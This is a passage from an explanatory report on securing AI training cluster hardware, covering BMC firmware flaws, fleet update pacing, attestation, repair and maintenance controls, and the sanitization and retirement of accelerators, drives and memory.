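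BMCs need a separate network partly because their older management protocol, IPMI, has a weakness that no update can remove, since the standard requires it. Before authenticating a user, the controller sends a value derived from that user's password, which an attacker can use to test guesses offline. Moore scanned about 130,000 management devices on internal company networks and found that 47% gave out such values. A site-wide BMC password like the one NICo sets therefore has to be long and random.

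A separate management network may not be fully isolated from the servers it manages. Some boards let the baseboard management controller (BMC) share the host's network port, where the access rules were written for the server. On many machines, a host administrator can also send the BMC commands over an internal connection without a BMC password. An intruder who takes over the host could then use the BMC to reach the management network.

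Moore recommends isolating each BMC's network interface instead of putting many on one shared network, according to TechSpot. If 1,250 controllers can all contact each other, one compromised controller can attack the other 1,249, even if outsiders cannot get in. Moore also advises operators to block the host's access to the BMC and switch off IPMI where possible. InfoQ's *BMC Vulnerabilities Put Thousands of Servers at Risk of Hardware-Level Compromise* (2026) adds that sometimes neither the infrastructure team nor the security team takes responsibility for BMCs, so a company should make clear who is responsible.

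### The MegaRAC flaw and its successors

In March 2025, the security company Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in MegaRAC, BMC firmware that AMI supplies to many server makers. The flaw, CVE-2024-54085, has the maximum severity score of 10. An attacker who can reach the BMC's Redfish interface can make a request look as if it came from the server itself, and the BMC then skips the login. The Stack reports that this lets a remote attacker create an administrator account, and lists Asus, ASRock, HPE, Gigabyte, NetApp, Lenovo and Siemens among the affected makers.

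An attacker could next alter firmware, restart servers endlessly or damage hardware with excessive voltage, according to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*. Eclypsium sells protection against such attacks, but the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2025) also treated the flaw as urgent, adding it to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities on evidence of active attacks. It was the first BMC flaw in the catalogue. *Actively exploited vulnerability gives extraordinary control over server fleets* (Goodin, 2025) reported that no details of the attacks had been published, so it is unclear whether they affected any AI cluster.

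The time to patch depended on the server maker, because each one had to build AMI's correction into its own firmware:

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| March 11 | Eclypsium discloses the flaw |
| March | HPE fixes its Cray XD670, a server for AI work |
| By late April | HPE and Lenovo have released fixes |
| June 25 | CISA confirms attacks; some makers still have no fix |
| July 16 | US federal agencies must have dealt with the flaw |

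The disclosure and attack dates come from Censys' *July 2 Advisory*, and the federal deadline from NIST's *CVE-2024-54085*. GIXtools' *AMI MegaRAC authentication bypass flaw is being exploitated, CISA warns* reports HPE's early fix. The April entry comes from a UAE government alert published by ADGM, Abu Dhabi's financial centre. Attacks were confirmed 106 days after disclosure, when some operators were still waiting for a fix.

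In August 2026, Moore presented a much larger set of BMC flaws, with 123 confirmed findings across 31 makers. Most require a login, but four chains of flaws give an attacker administrator access without one. The affected software includes OpenBMC, an open-source project that NVIDIA and several large cloud companies build on. On the internal networks Moore scanned, an attacker could take over 8% of devices without a password using previously known flaws, and 29% with the new flaws.

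Moore used language models to help examine 282 firmware versions from 40 makers. The work took 38 billion tokens in one month. Attackers can do the same, so operators should probably expect to install urgent BMC updates more often. AI companies are also looking for these flaws. NVIDIA says its researchers found 18 in a common BMC firmware package and developed nine working attacks, and Supermicro credits the AI cloud company CoreWeave with finding another.

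### Updating firmware across the fleet

A careful update goes through seven steps:

1. **Test.** Staff install the release on a few servers of each model and run a training workload for several days, watching for errors and loss of speed.
2. **Sign.** The operator checks the maker's signature and adds its own if the hardware supports an owner's signature, as Caliptra does.
3. **Stage.** The operator copies the release to local storage and adds its reference value to the verifier's policy. Without this, the first updated servers would fail attestation.
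4. **Drain.** The scheduler stops sending work to the server and moves its part of the job to a spare.
5. **Install.** The server loads the new firmware and restarts.
6. **Attest.** The verifier confirms the new measurement before the key service gives the server any secrets.
7. **Retire.** The operator removes the old reference value, so a server that goes back to the old release will fail.

Between the third and seventh steps, the policy accepts both releases, so an attacker could put the old one back on an updated server without failing a check. An operator that keeps a separate policy for each machine, as Google does, can avoid this by removing each server's old value as soon as that server is updated. Raising the rollback counter in the fuses should come last because nobody can undo it.

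The pace is harder to choose. Take 10,000 accelerators in 1,250 servers, and suppose the new release has a fault that takes two days to appear:

| Servers updated per day | Time to finish | Average time a server stays exposed | Servers with the faulty release after two days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 days | 50 days | 25 |
| 5% | 20 days | 10 days | 125 |
| 20% | 5 days | 2.5 days | 500 |
| 100% | 1 day | Under a day | 1,250 |

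Updating 1% of servers a day leaves some exposed for about 100 days, which is too long for a flaw like the one in MegaRAC. An operator that received the fix on April 25 and updated at that rate would still have had 39% of its servers exposed when CISA confirmed attacks. To finish within the three weeks between that confirmation and the federal deadline, it would have had to update about 5% a day. Guo and Tomlinson also report that the time between a flaw's disclosure and its first use in an attack has fallen sharply since 2018.

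Updating servers faster than spares can replace them interrupts training. If each update takes an hour, three spare servers allow the operator to update 72 servers a day, or just under 6% of the cluster, while the job continues. At 20% a day, about 11 servers would be offline at any moment, so the job would have to run on fewer servers or stop.

Stopping all 10,000 accelerators for an hour would cost only $30,000 in lost computing time. The greater danger is a bad software release, which the Trusted Computing Group warns can make an entire fleet unsafe at once. A release that disabled every accelerator would cost $720,000 a day.

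A mixed pace avoids the worst of both approaches. The operator could update 12 servers and watch them for two days, update 60 more and watch for another two, then stop the job on the fifth day and update the rest. Until every server is updated, the operator can often make the flaw harder to reach. For a BMC flaw, it can restrict access to the management network. For the EDK2 flaw, it could switch off network boot on servers that don't need it.

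### When the flawed component writes the reports

Attestation is less reliable if the flaw is in the firmware that signs the reports, because a compromised device can then report that it runs any version, including the corrected one. The Trusted Computing Group nevertheless describes attestation as especially useful for recovering from flaws that could make a device misreport its state.

Recovery relies on the chain of keys described earlier, in which each layer's key depends on the code that the layer below has measured. If the flaw is in the main firmware, the operator installs the corrected version and restarts the device. The layer below measures the new firmware and derives a new key for it, which the flawed version could not have computed. The verifier then rejects every report signed with the old key, so a device still running the flawed firmware can't pass by reporting the new version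 number.

This works only if the layer below is sound. A flaw in the first firmware can be repaired from the ROM in the same way, but there is no layer below the ROM, so if the ROM itself is flawed, the operator can only restrict the device's use or replace it.

Some BMCs offer much weaker evidence because they only report their own version number. Moore cites iLOBleed, malware found in HPE's BMCs in 2021, which faked a firmware upgrade and stayed in place. A separate root of trust that measures the BMC's firmware before it starts could expose the fake upgrade.

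The fix may also be incomplete. In January 2025, Supermicro's BMCs turned out to have a flaw that let an attacker get past the check on new firmware. *Have you patched?* (Ivanov, 2026) reports that researchers at the security company Binarly then found a way around the fix. A server could therefore accurately report that it had the corrected version and still be vulnerable.

A repaired device can be trusted with new secrets, but the old ones may have leaked before the flaw was fixed. The operator therefore has to replace the server's credentials and any checkpoint keys it held, and cancel attestation results that other systems are still accepting. The operator can't do anything similar for model weights, because new keys don't affect a copy someone has already stolen and decrypted.

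### Between one tenant and the next

When a customer's rental ends, the operator has to clear the accelerator's memory before the next tenant arrives. Overwriting 192 gigabytes of HBM at 8 terabytes per second would take about 0.024 seconds, so there is little reason to skip it. The operator also has to clear the host's memory and local disks, and should do all of this itself instead of relying on the departing tenant's software.

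Firmware needs more attention when a tenant rents a whole physical server. In 2019, Eclypsium showed that an attacker could rent such a server, alter its BMC firmware and return it with the changes still in place for the next customer. An operator can prevent much of this by blocking the host's route to the BMC before the rental starts. Moore notes that providers of such servers already do this.

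After the rental, the operator should reinstall the firmware on the BMC, the host and the network cards, reset accounts and settings, and attest the server again before offering it to anyone. Restarting the host doesn't restart the BMC, which keeps running until the server loses mains power.

A company that trains only its own models has a milder version of this problem. A server that has run an experiment with outside code should go through the same process before it receives the weights of an important model.

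### A faulty chip or a saboteur?

Attestation doesn't help against silent data corruption (unreported wrong results) because a chip with a defective arithmetic circuit can still run the right firmware.

Averaging gradients across accelerators hides small errors, but a large one could still ruin a training step. If one of 10,000 accelerators returns 32,768 instead of 0.5, the average shifts by more than 3. A small error that recurs for weeks may be worse because nobody notices it.

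Google combines software checks, hardware screening and redundancy, according to Guo and Tomlinson. One form of redundancy is to repeat some of the work on another chip and compare the results. Suppose a faulty chip makes a mistake in one step out of 1,000, and the operator repeats 1% of its steps. Catching a mistake will take 100,000 steps on average, or nearly 12 days at ten seconds per step. Screening is quicker for a chip already under suspicion. The operator takes the chip out of the job, runs calculations with known answers on it, and can expect a mistake after about 1,000 of them.

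Guo and Tomlinson give no method for telling a defect from sabotage. The clues below follow from how the two differ, but none is conclusive:

| Check | More typical of a defect | More typical of sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the calculation on the same chip | The error comes and goes with temperature or load | The error appears only in the real job |
| Run the same work on another chip in the server | The error disappears | The error continues, if the attacker altered the host or the job |
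| Reinstall approved firmware | The error continues | The error disappears |
| Look at which results are wrong | They have no obvious purpose | They affect particular data or safety tests |
| Compare with access and update records | Nothing unusual happened | The errors began after an unexplained visit or change |

An altered circuit would be the hardest kind of sabotage to tell from a defect, because in both cases the error would stay with the chip and survive new firmware. A patient attacker could also make the errors look random. The operator should remove the chip either way. But a defect usually affects one chip, while a saboteur may have altered others, so the operator should save the chip's logs and signed reports and check machines with the same supplier, firmware or technician before treating the fault as routine.

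## What changes when hardware is repaired or replaced?

Taking a suspect accelerator out of a job starts a repair, which undoes part of what enrolment established. Someone opens the rack, removes a part that may hold secrets, and installs one that is new to the cluster.

### How often does hardware fail?

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) reports that a training job on 16,384 accelerators stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days. Meta attributed about 78% of these stops to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. It also stopped the job 47 times on purpose, for example to upgrade firmware.

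Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, give newer figures from Meta. A recurring job on about 32,000 accelerators had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, and hardware again caused 78% of them. Scaling these rates up to 100,000 accelerators gives:

| Basis | Interruptions per day | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| The Llama 3 rate | 47 | 30 minutes |
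| The newer job's rate, assuming eight accelerators per server | 29 | 50 minutes |
| Meta's own estimate for 100,000 accelerators | 80 | 18 minutes |

Meta's estimate is well above what either job's failure rate would give, so failures may grow faster than the number of accelerators. Network equipment alone could cause many of them. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that even if each link between a network card and a switch lasted five years on average, a 100,000-accelerator job would probably fail within half an hour.

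Many interruptions don't lead to a replacement. In the newer job, the accelerators' HBM caused 23% of interruptions, but software bugs caused 7%, and restarting the server usually fixed operating system kernel faults. At a ByteDance cluster described in *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026), software accounted for 46% of maintenance tickets, hardware for 41% and the facility or environment for 13%. Accelerators can also repair some memory faults themselves. According to NVIDIA's *RMA Policy*, they replace faulty rows with spare ones, and Blackwell can switch to a spare memory channel. An accelerator with this kind of fault qualifies for return only after the repairs run out and NVIDIA's diagnostic tool confirms the failure.

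Figures for actual hardware repairs are harder to find. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month at IBM, with many failures needing repair by the vendor. If that rate applied to the 12,500 servers in a cluster of 100,000 accelerators, between 8 and 21 servers would need work every day. With so many routine visits, an intruder posing as a technician would be harder to notice.

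### One fault, several visits

*HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google repairs its AI machines. Monitoring software takes a faulty machine offline for a series of tests that lasts many hours. A diagnosis system then identifies a suspected part from more than 100 replaceable ones and gives a technician repair instructions. For a CPU fault, the technician first removes and reinserts the processor, then replaces it if the fault persists, and replaces the motherboard as the last step. The machine goes back for testing after each attempt.

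One fault can lead technicians to open the same machine several times, and they sometimes remove parts that still work. When a machine had both memory errors and slow PCIe traffic, Google's older rule-based system ordered repairs for both, although a faulty memory module was causing both problems. Google's newer system uses a neural network that takes the machine's internal connections into account, and it cut average repair time by 18% on H100 machines and 16% on one type of TPU machine. Better diagnosis should also help security, because staff must erase, guard or ship every part removed by mistake. The memory and keys in a part labeled "defective" may still work.

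Wen and colleagues also mention that repair records occasionally list the wrong action. If an operator makes 20 replacements a day and technicians record 1% of them wrongly, the inventory gains 73 errors a year. Each error could later make a genuine device look unauthorized, and staff who see many such mismatches may start to ignore them. Reading device identities electronically before and after each repair visit would prevent most of these errors.

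Some faults may be deliberate. Lin and colleagues point out that a customer could use GPUThor to make a card qualify for a free replacement. An intruder who can cause or fake a fault could similarly trigger a repair visit to a particular machine, which is useful if a technician is an accomplice.

### Replacing one tray, step by step

Suppose a tray holds four accelerators, and one of them has a memory fault that it can't repair. Operators have published parts of their repair procedures, but there seems to be no complete public account for a training cluster. The sequence below combines published practice with the controls described in earlier sections.

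| Step | What the operator does | Evidence it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Drain the job | Moves the tray's work to a spare, then saves the fault logs and a last signed report | Scheduler log, fault logs, attestation report |
| Withdraw credentials | Revokes the tray's credentials, takes its devices off the accepted list and changes any checkpoint keys it held | Revocation record, key service log |
| Clear memory | Overwrites the memory and erases stored keys, if the tray still responds | A completion message, which is weak evidence if the firmware is suspect |
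| Open the rack | Has two people check the repair order before they unlock the rack | Door log, video, names, list of tools |
| Record the swap | Scans both trays and seals the old one in a numbered container | Both sets of serial numbers, seal number, two signatures |
| Check the spare | Compares its seals and parts with the supplier's signed records | Inspection record, result of the certificate check |
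| Enrol the spare | Puts it through the same enrolment as a new device | Signed reports from before and after the firmware update, new credentials |
| Update the topology | Signs a new record of which device is in which slot and tests the connections | New signed record, result of the topology check |

The operator has to withdraw the tray's credentials before anyone opens the rack. Otherwise, someone could connect the tray in another room and request keys as a member of the cluster. The saved logs and report matter most if the fault later turns out to be sabotage, because clearing the memory destroys any evidence it held.

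Spare machines let the job continue during a repair or replacement. Salpekar and colleagues found that requesting replacement machines from Meta's internal cloud could take up to five minutes, so they keep some accelerators on standby. A standby machine has already passed enrolment, but it should attest again before it receives any keys. The operator may also have to drain more than one tray. Google Cloud's *A developer’s guide to architecting reliable GPU infrastructure at scale* notes that problems in rack-scale systems can affect several connected trays and may need coordinated handling.

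### A device too broken to erase

A failed accelerator may be unable to carry out an erase command or sign a report confirming the erasure. HBM loses its contents without power, but the tray may also contain drives, firmware storage and device keys that survive. NIST's SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls on which the SL5 draft builds, requires the operator to clear volatile memory and remove or disconnect permanent storage before a technician without the necessary clearance starts work. If a component can't be cleared, removed or disconnected, the operator needs alternative safeguards.

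If the drives were always encrypted and their keys are in a separate key service, the operator can delete the keys even though the tray is dead. However, someone with a laboratory might extract the accelerator's own identity key from the discarded chip. The maker may not want to revoke that key's certificate if it plans to repair the part and sell or reissue it, so removing the accelerator from the operator's own list of accepted devices is a more dependable way to block it.

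### Diagnostic tools and open debug ports

Ordinary diagnostic tools collect data that the operator may not want to share. NVIDIA's *RMA Process* describes one that gathers system details and message logs to support a return request. These logs could reveal machine names, software versions or the timing of jobs, so somebody should review them before they leave the site. For the most protected areas, the SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues allows only software that the organisation has tested and signed. A technician couldn't simply bring a diagnostic program on a USB stick, and the operator would have to approve each tool before it was needed.

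Some faults require access through a debug port. A chip with Caliptra clears its device secret before opening the port, but that doesn't remove model weights from the accelerator's memory. The operator should clear this memory before authorising debugging. After debugging, the operator should restart the device and attest it again as if it were new.

The debug history in an SPDM report is optional, so the repair record may be the only evidence that a debug port was open. If a maker uses the same authorisation keys for a whole product line, anyone who steals those keys and can reach the hardware could open the debug ports on many chips. Makers have published little about the debug access their repair tools and laboratories use on accelerators. An operator that wants this information should ask for it in the purchase contract, including a list of the tools and the access each one needs.

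### Refurbished parts and the spares room

A refurbished spare may be genuine, with a valid certificate, but have an unknown history. The operator should enrol it as used hardware, which includes checking for a previous owner's keys and settings. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) says that machines with earlier failures are more likely to fail again, even after repair, so the developers exclude them before large-scale training. In Meta's newer job, seven servers caused all 37 interruptions from numerical errors such as silent data corruption.

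New spares need protection as well. An attacker who can't reach the cluster might alter one tray in the storeroom and wait for a technician to install it. An operator that uses ten trays a day from a stock of 200, oldest first, will install the altered one within about 20 days. The storeroom therefore needs much the same locks and records as the cluster, and a spare that was checked on arrival needs to be checked again on the day it is installed.

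### Should the operator send the part back?

An operator that returns a failed accelerator gets a warranty replacement, and the maker can investigate the failure. According to NVIDIA's guide, the company uses returns to confirm the failure and find its root cause. But the operator loses control of the part. Dell's *Keep Your GPU* (2024) sets the terms of a paid service that lets customers keep failed accelerators. If a customer sends a part back anyway, it becomes Dell's property, and Dell has no obligation to return it or remove any data from it.

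The service has limits that matter for a large fleet. It covers one repair per server during the contract, and a customer can keep no more than 5% of its covered accelerators. It also excludes parts that Dell recalls for safety reasons or decides to replace proactively, so a recall could require a customer to hand over many parts at once.

Suppose an operator covers 100,000 accelerators for three years, and 5% fail each year. About 15,000 would fail, and the cap would let the operator keep 5,000. It would have to return the other 10,000 or buy replacements itself for $300 million, at the $30,000 per accelerator assumed earlier. The limit of one repair per server would also be a problem, because about a third of servers with eight accelerators would have more than one failure.

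NVIDIA has sold similar services for its own systems. Its *Media Retention Services* (2020) explains that customers may be unable to return a component because sensitive data could remain in its memory. Less public information is available about what happens to data on parts that customers do return. A customer who asked about this in *Questions*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, got an informal answer about the drive, which is not enough for an operator that has to account for model weights.

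Destroying every failed part means customers don't have to trust the maker with any data left on it, but it also prevents the maker from finding out why the part failed. This harms security as well as engineering, because the maker has the design files and the laboratory, and so has the best chance of discovering that an apparent defect is an altered circuit. If many customers destroy their failed parts, the maker may also miss a pattern that no single customer could see.

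A reasonable compromise is to return the parts that the operator has erased and keep the rest. If a suspicious part still contains secrets, the operator could ask the maker's engineers to examine it on site. The operator has a little time to decide, because NVIDIA's support terms allow the replacement to arrive before the old part goes back. Until then, the operator should keep the failed part in a locked store with its own inventory.

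### Technicians, tools and remote accounts

Operators often depend on outside technicians. NVIDIA may send its own to help replace parts, and *SIGMA* (2025) reports that outside servicing schedules were the main limit on repair time in a cluster of about 2,000 accelerators. These technicians need access to the hardware but seldom to the data on it.

SP 800-53 requires operators to keep a list of authorised maintenance staff and to supervise anyone who isn't on it. For technicians without the necessary clearance, it calls for an escort with the technical knowledge to follow the work. An escort without that knowledge, such as a security guard, could watch a whole repair and still miss someone installing one of the interposers described earlier.

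The SL5 draft's two-person rule goes further, requiring one of the two cleared staff to continuously escort any vendor's technician and log what the technician does. The draft also quotes NIST's advice to rotate the pairs, which makes collusion harder. If there are 20 repairs a day and each takes two one-hour visits by a pair, the work takes 80 staff-hours a day, or a full day's work for ten people. If staff are scarce and a server with eight accelerators waits an extra day, the lost computing time costs $576 at the earlier rate.

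The maintenance controls in SP 800-53 cover tools and remote work too:

- The operator approves maintenance tools and inspects those that technicians bring in. It checks diagnostic media for malicious code before use.
- A tool that has stored the operator's data, such as a technician's laptop, can't leave until the operator has removed the data or approved an exception.
- Someone has to approve and monitor remote maintenance. The person doing it must log in with strong authentication, and the operator closes the session and the network connection when the work is done.
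- A named person approves each removal of equipment for repair elsewhere. After any repair, the operator checks that the affected security controls still work.

A remote maintenance account is most dangerous when it stays active between repairs. The operator can create an account for one repair order, limit it to the affected server's BMC and have it expire after a few hours. The isolated network in the SL5 draft rules out remote access by the maker. The draft also bans wireless and video-conferencing devices from the protected areas, so a technician can't show a fault to a colleague by video. Staff would have to carry reviewed logs out and approved instructions back in, which would slow difficult repairs.

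The SL5 draft has no separate section on maintenance. It covers only measures that take a long time to prepare, and expects operators to also adopt most controls from existing high-security standards. Operators' public accounts mostly concern uptime. Google has described its diagnosis and repair loop in detail, and CoreWeave's *What Comes Next* mentions automated draining and the management of whole racks. Far less public evidence exists about how often escorts catch a mistake, how many failed parts go missing, or whether anyone has used a repair visit to attack an AI cluster.

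## How is hardware retired without leaving data or trust behind?

Repairs take parts out of a cluster a few at a time, but eventually an operator retires whole racks. It must then remove its secrets from the hardware and, separately, remove the credentials, list entries and accounts that make other machines trust that hardware. If it wipes a server and sells it while the key service still accepts it, the buyer may be able to request the key to the model weights.

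### Removing the device's standing

A careful operator would start before anyone unplugs the machine:

1. The key service stops releasing keys to the device, and staff change any shared keys it held.
2. The operator revokes the credentials it issued to the server.
3. It deletes the device from the verifier's list and moves its inventory entry to an archive.
4. It closes accounts on the BMC, along with any remote maintenance or monitoring accounts for that machine.
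5. It sanitizes every part that can hold data.
6. It releases ownership so that the next owner can install their own keys.

All six steps leave intact the identity that the maker gave the device, as they should, because the next owner needs it. A retired accelerator will therefore still pass NVIDIA's checks, and only the operator's own list distinguishes it from accelerators still in use. Retired CPUs are a greater concern, because a buyer who extracts the key from one that is still on the list could forge reports that the verifier accepts.

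If all the baseboard management controllers (BMCs) at a site share one password, a single discarded board could reveal it and expose the machines still in use. If a board is too broken to reset, the operator should destroy its storage and change the password on every other machine.

Owners often forget to erase network equipment before disposing of it. In 2023, the security company ESET reported on 18 used routers it had bought. More than half of those it examined still had their previous owner's configuration, and every one of these contained credentials for private network connections or scrambled administrator passwords.

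Releasing ownership can be the hardest step. If the operator burned the hash of its own key into a Caliptra chip's fuses, the chip will keep requiring that key's signature on its firmware. The next owner may depend on the operator for every update, unless the maker has provided a way to transfer ownership. An operator that plans to sell should check whether the maker has done so before it burns the fuses.

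### What can remain in each part

| Part | What may remain | How long without power | What works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator memory (HBM) | Weights, gradients, training data | Probably seconds to minutes | Overwrite it, then leave the power off |
| Host memory | Weights, keys, training data | Usually seconds, longer when cold | Overwrite it, then leave the power off |
| Solid-state drives | Checkpoints, datasets, logs | Up to years | Use the drive's erase command, or destroy it |
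| Firmware flash | Altered firmware, settings, fault logs | Up to years | Rewrite it with external equipment, or replace the chip |
| Management controller (BMC) | Accounts, passwords, network addresses | Up to years | Delete accounts, reset settings, reinstall firmware |
| Network cards | Settings, encryption keys, sometimes a whole operating system | Up to years | Erase built-in storage, reset, reinstall firmware |
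| Security chips | The operator's keys and certificates | Up to years | Clear the chip and revoke its certificates |
| Fuses | Device secret, hash of the owner's key, rollback counter | Permanently | Burn the remaining bits of a secret, if the chip allows it |

For flash chips, rewriting from outside matters mainly when the operator suspects the firmware.

Hardware makers can provide a statement of volatility, which lists the memories in a product that keep data without power. It is best to request one before buying, because what it lists affects how much the hardware will be worth later. Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025) warn in *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* that vendors may describe the same details differently, so buyers should compare these statements carefully.

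### How long memory keeps its contents

Working memory (DRAM) stores bits as charges that leak away unless the computer keeps refreshing them. *Errors in Flash-Memory-Based Solid-State Drives* (2017) gives typical retention times of milliseconds to seconds for DRAM cells and several days to years for flash.

DRAM can hold data long enough after losing power for an attacker to read it. *Lest We Remember* showed that the contents last for several seconds at room temperature, even if the memory is removed from the board. In a cold-boot attack, the attacker cuts the power and quickly reads what is left, looking for encryption keys.

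*Research of RAM data remanence times, part 2* (2025), by the firmware company 3mdeb, reports newer measurements of 12 DDR4 and DDR5 modules in laptops and desktops at about 18–19 °C. The testers filled the memory with known patterns, switched off the power for a set time and counted the changed bits. Once half the bits have changed, the contents are no better than random.

Most modules had nothing useful left after about three seconds. One 4-gigabyte DDR4 module lasted far longer. The last two columns below assume that bits change independently:

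| Time without power | Changed bits | Chance that a 16-bit weight is intact | Chance that a 256-bit key is intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 0.13% | 98% | 72% |
| 20 seconds | 5.78% | 39% | About 1 in 4 million |
| 80 seconds | 47.52% | Under 0.01% | Practically none |
| 120 seconds | 49.51% | Under 0.01% | Practically none |

An attacker may still be able to recover a key after some of its bits have decayed. After 20 seconds without power, the key would have about 15 wrong bits, and *Lest We Remember* describes ways to reconstruct keys from partly decayed memory.

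3mdeb's *Conclusions from RAM data remanence tests* (2025) recommends waiting two minutes after shutdown before leaving an untested computer unattended. An operator can't infer much from the memory's brand, because one 8-gigabyte module lost its data almost immediately while another from the same product line kept it longer. 3mdeb ran each test series only once and couldn't separate the effects of hardware and temperature.

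Cold makes these times much longer. *Enabling Effective Error Mitigation in Memory Chips That Use On-Die Error-Correcting Codes* (2022) reports tests on 368 low-power DRAM chips in which retention failures rose about tenfold for every 10 °C of warming. *Improving DRAM Performance, Reliability, and Security by Rigorously Understanding Intrinsic DRAM Operation* (2023) cites an experiment in which Halderman and colleagues cooled a chip to −50 °C with a can of compressed air, and the chip kept 99.9% of its data for minutes.

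Servers normally use error-correcting memory, which 3mdeb couldn't measure because the firmware overwrites it at start-up. The overwriting also hinders an attacker who restarts the same server, but it may not hinder one who moves the memory modules to a machine with modified firmware.

None of these experiments tested HBM, and there seems to be no public measurement of how long an accelerator's memory keeps data after losing power. HBM is a form of DRAM, so its contents should fade in a similar way, though an attacker can't unplug it like a memory module. The missing evidence matters most if someone steals an accelerator from a running rack, and much less at retirement. The operator can then overwrite the HBM in a fraction of a second, as it does between tenants, and leave the rack unplugged overnight.

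Processors also have on-chip memory, called SRAM. *SRAM Has No Chill* (Mahmod and Hicks, 2025) describes how attackers can steal on-chip secrets from embedded systems by exploiting the separate power supplies of different parts of a chip. *Chypothermia* (2026) proposes reading memory that extreme cold has preserved. Both attacks work only if the attacker reaches the chip before its contents fade, so a chip that has spent a week in a warehouse should be safe from them.

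Ageing could leave longer-lasting traces of data, because a transistor that holds the same value for a long time changes slightly. *Chypothermia* mentions earlier attacks that used this effect to reconstruct erased data. Training changes the weights at every step, so a key that stays in one place for years is probably a better target than the weights.

### Clear, purge and destroy

NIST's guide to sanitization is SP 800-88. Chandramouli and Hibbard completed Revision 2 in September 2025, the first update since 2014. Their July draft sets out three methods:

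| Method | How it works | What it should withstand | Reusable afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Overwrites all storage the user can address, or resets the device | Simple recovery through the normal interface | Yes |
| Purge | Erases data with dedicated commands, or erases the keys to it | State-of-the-art laboratory techniques | Usually |
| Destroy | Burns, melts or breaks up the device | State-of-the-art laboratory techniques | No |

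Clearing works poorly on solid-state drives because they have spare storage and move data around to spread out the wear. In one of the draft's examples, a drive has 1,024 gigabytes of physical storage but the user can reach only 900, so overwriting could miss the other 124 gigabytes, or 12%. Repeating it doesn't help much, and the draft advises against the old practice of overwriting a drive many times, in some cases 39.

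A purge command can reach the spare storage, but the operator has to trust that the drive's maker implemented it properly. Chandramouli and Hibbard therefore distinguish verification, which checks that the process finished, from validation, which decides whether the data is gone. For example, a degausser, which erases magnetic disks with a strong magnetic field, may run perfectly on a solid-state drive and leave all the data in place.

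Physically destroying storage can also leave data behind. The draft warns against shredding or pulverizing storage for anything but the least sensitive data, because modern chips hold so much in so little space. Suppose a flash chip stores 128 gigabytes on 64 square millimetres. A fragment measuring 2 millimetres by 2 millimetres could still contain 8 gigabytes, enough for many keys, though reading it would take a capable laboratory.

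According to Connolly's *NIST 800-88 Rev.2*, an article published by the erasure company Blancco, the final version keeps this warning. It also recommends purging over clearing whenever possible, and destroying storage that held highly sensitive data if it is leaving the organisation. An operator that puts frontier weights in this category would destroy every drive that held them, and an ordinary shredder wouldn't be enough.

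### When erasing the key fails

Many drives encrypt everything they store. To purge such a drive, the operator can have it erase its encryption key, which typically takes a fraction of a second however large the drive is. The encrypted data stays where it is, but nobody can read it without the key. This is called cryptographic erase, and the draft describes several ways it can go wrong:

- The drive already contained sensitive data before somebody switched encryption on.
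- A copy of the key exists elsewhere, such as in a backup.
- The drive uses several keys and erases only some of them.
- Some areas are unencrypted. In the draft's sample statement from an imaginary drive maker, the device logs survive the erase.
- The place where the drive stores the key is defective. The imaginary drive tries to overwrite it and may then report success anyway.
- The encryption is weak, or the key wasn't random enough.

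Connolly notes that the final version adds a caution about data that stays sensitive for a long time, because quantum computers or other advances could eventually break the encryption. Model weights may lose their value within a few years as better models appear, but training methods and personal data could stay sensitive for longer.

Backup copies of keys are the most likely problem in a training cluster, since a separate key service normally holds the checkpoint keys and backs them up. The operator has to find and delete every copy. Drives that also encrypt data with an internal key add a second layer of protection. If the operator erases that key too, someone who finds an old backup of the checkpoint key still can't read the drive.

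### OCP L.O.C.K. and the drive's own keys

According to OCP (2025), cloud providers currently destroy retired drives by default because they generally don't trust a drive's own erase function. OCP cites research that found weaknesses in the built-in encryption of solid-state drives. It addresses the problem with L.O.C.K. (Layered Open-source Cryptographic Key management), an extension to the Caliptra root of trust for self-encrypting drives.

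In an ordinary self-encrypting drive, the drive's firmware handles the encryption keys, so a bug in the firmware could leak them. With L.O.C.K., Caliptra loads the keys straight into the encryption circuit, and the drive's firmware never sees them unencrypted. Caliptra protects each key with a secret that it derives in stages:

hard key = KDF(device secret, random seed in fuses)

epoch key = KDF(hard key, soft key)

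protecting secret = KDF(epoch key, data owner's key, keys of any other parties)

A key derivation function (KDF) works much like the HMAC formula in DICE. Nobody can compute the final secret without every input, so erasing either the soft key or the seed of the hard key makes all the data on the drive unreadable.

The drive keeps the soft key in rewritable storage such as flash, where it can erase and replace the key as often as necessary, but a well-equipped laboratory might recover traces of an old key. To erase the hard key, the drive burns every bit of the fuses that hold the seed, which makes recovery much harder. It has between four and 16 fuse slots, and each works only once. After using them all, the drive can switch permanently to a seed of zeros and keep working, but it can no longer perform this stronger erase.

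A drive reports whether it has erased each key, and OCP designed the process so that others can check it through attestation. That is better evidence than a completion message from the firmware. OCP's threat model includes nation-states that steal a drive, cut it open and run their own firmware on it, which they may have signed with a key stolen from the maker.

L.O.C.K. still relies on the drive's firmware for important tasks, such as supplying random seeds and erasing keys in the right order, so OCP expects an outside S.A.F.E. review of each product. L.O.C.K. also does not protect data in the BMC, the network cards or other parts of the server.

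Microsoft developed L.O.C.K. with Google, Samsung, Kioxia and Solidigm, and OCP reports that Google and Microsoft have committed to it for their storage products. Version 1.0 is from September 2025, so most drives retired in 2026 are probably too old to have it.

### Sell, reuse, return or destroy?

Suppose an operator retires 100,000 accelerators that cost $30,000 each. If used ones sell for 15% of that price, the sale would bring in $450 million. If the 12,500 servers contain eight drives each and a used drive sells for $200, the drives would bring in $20 million.

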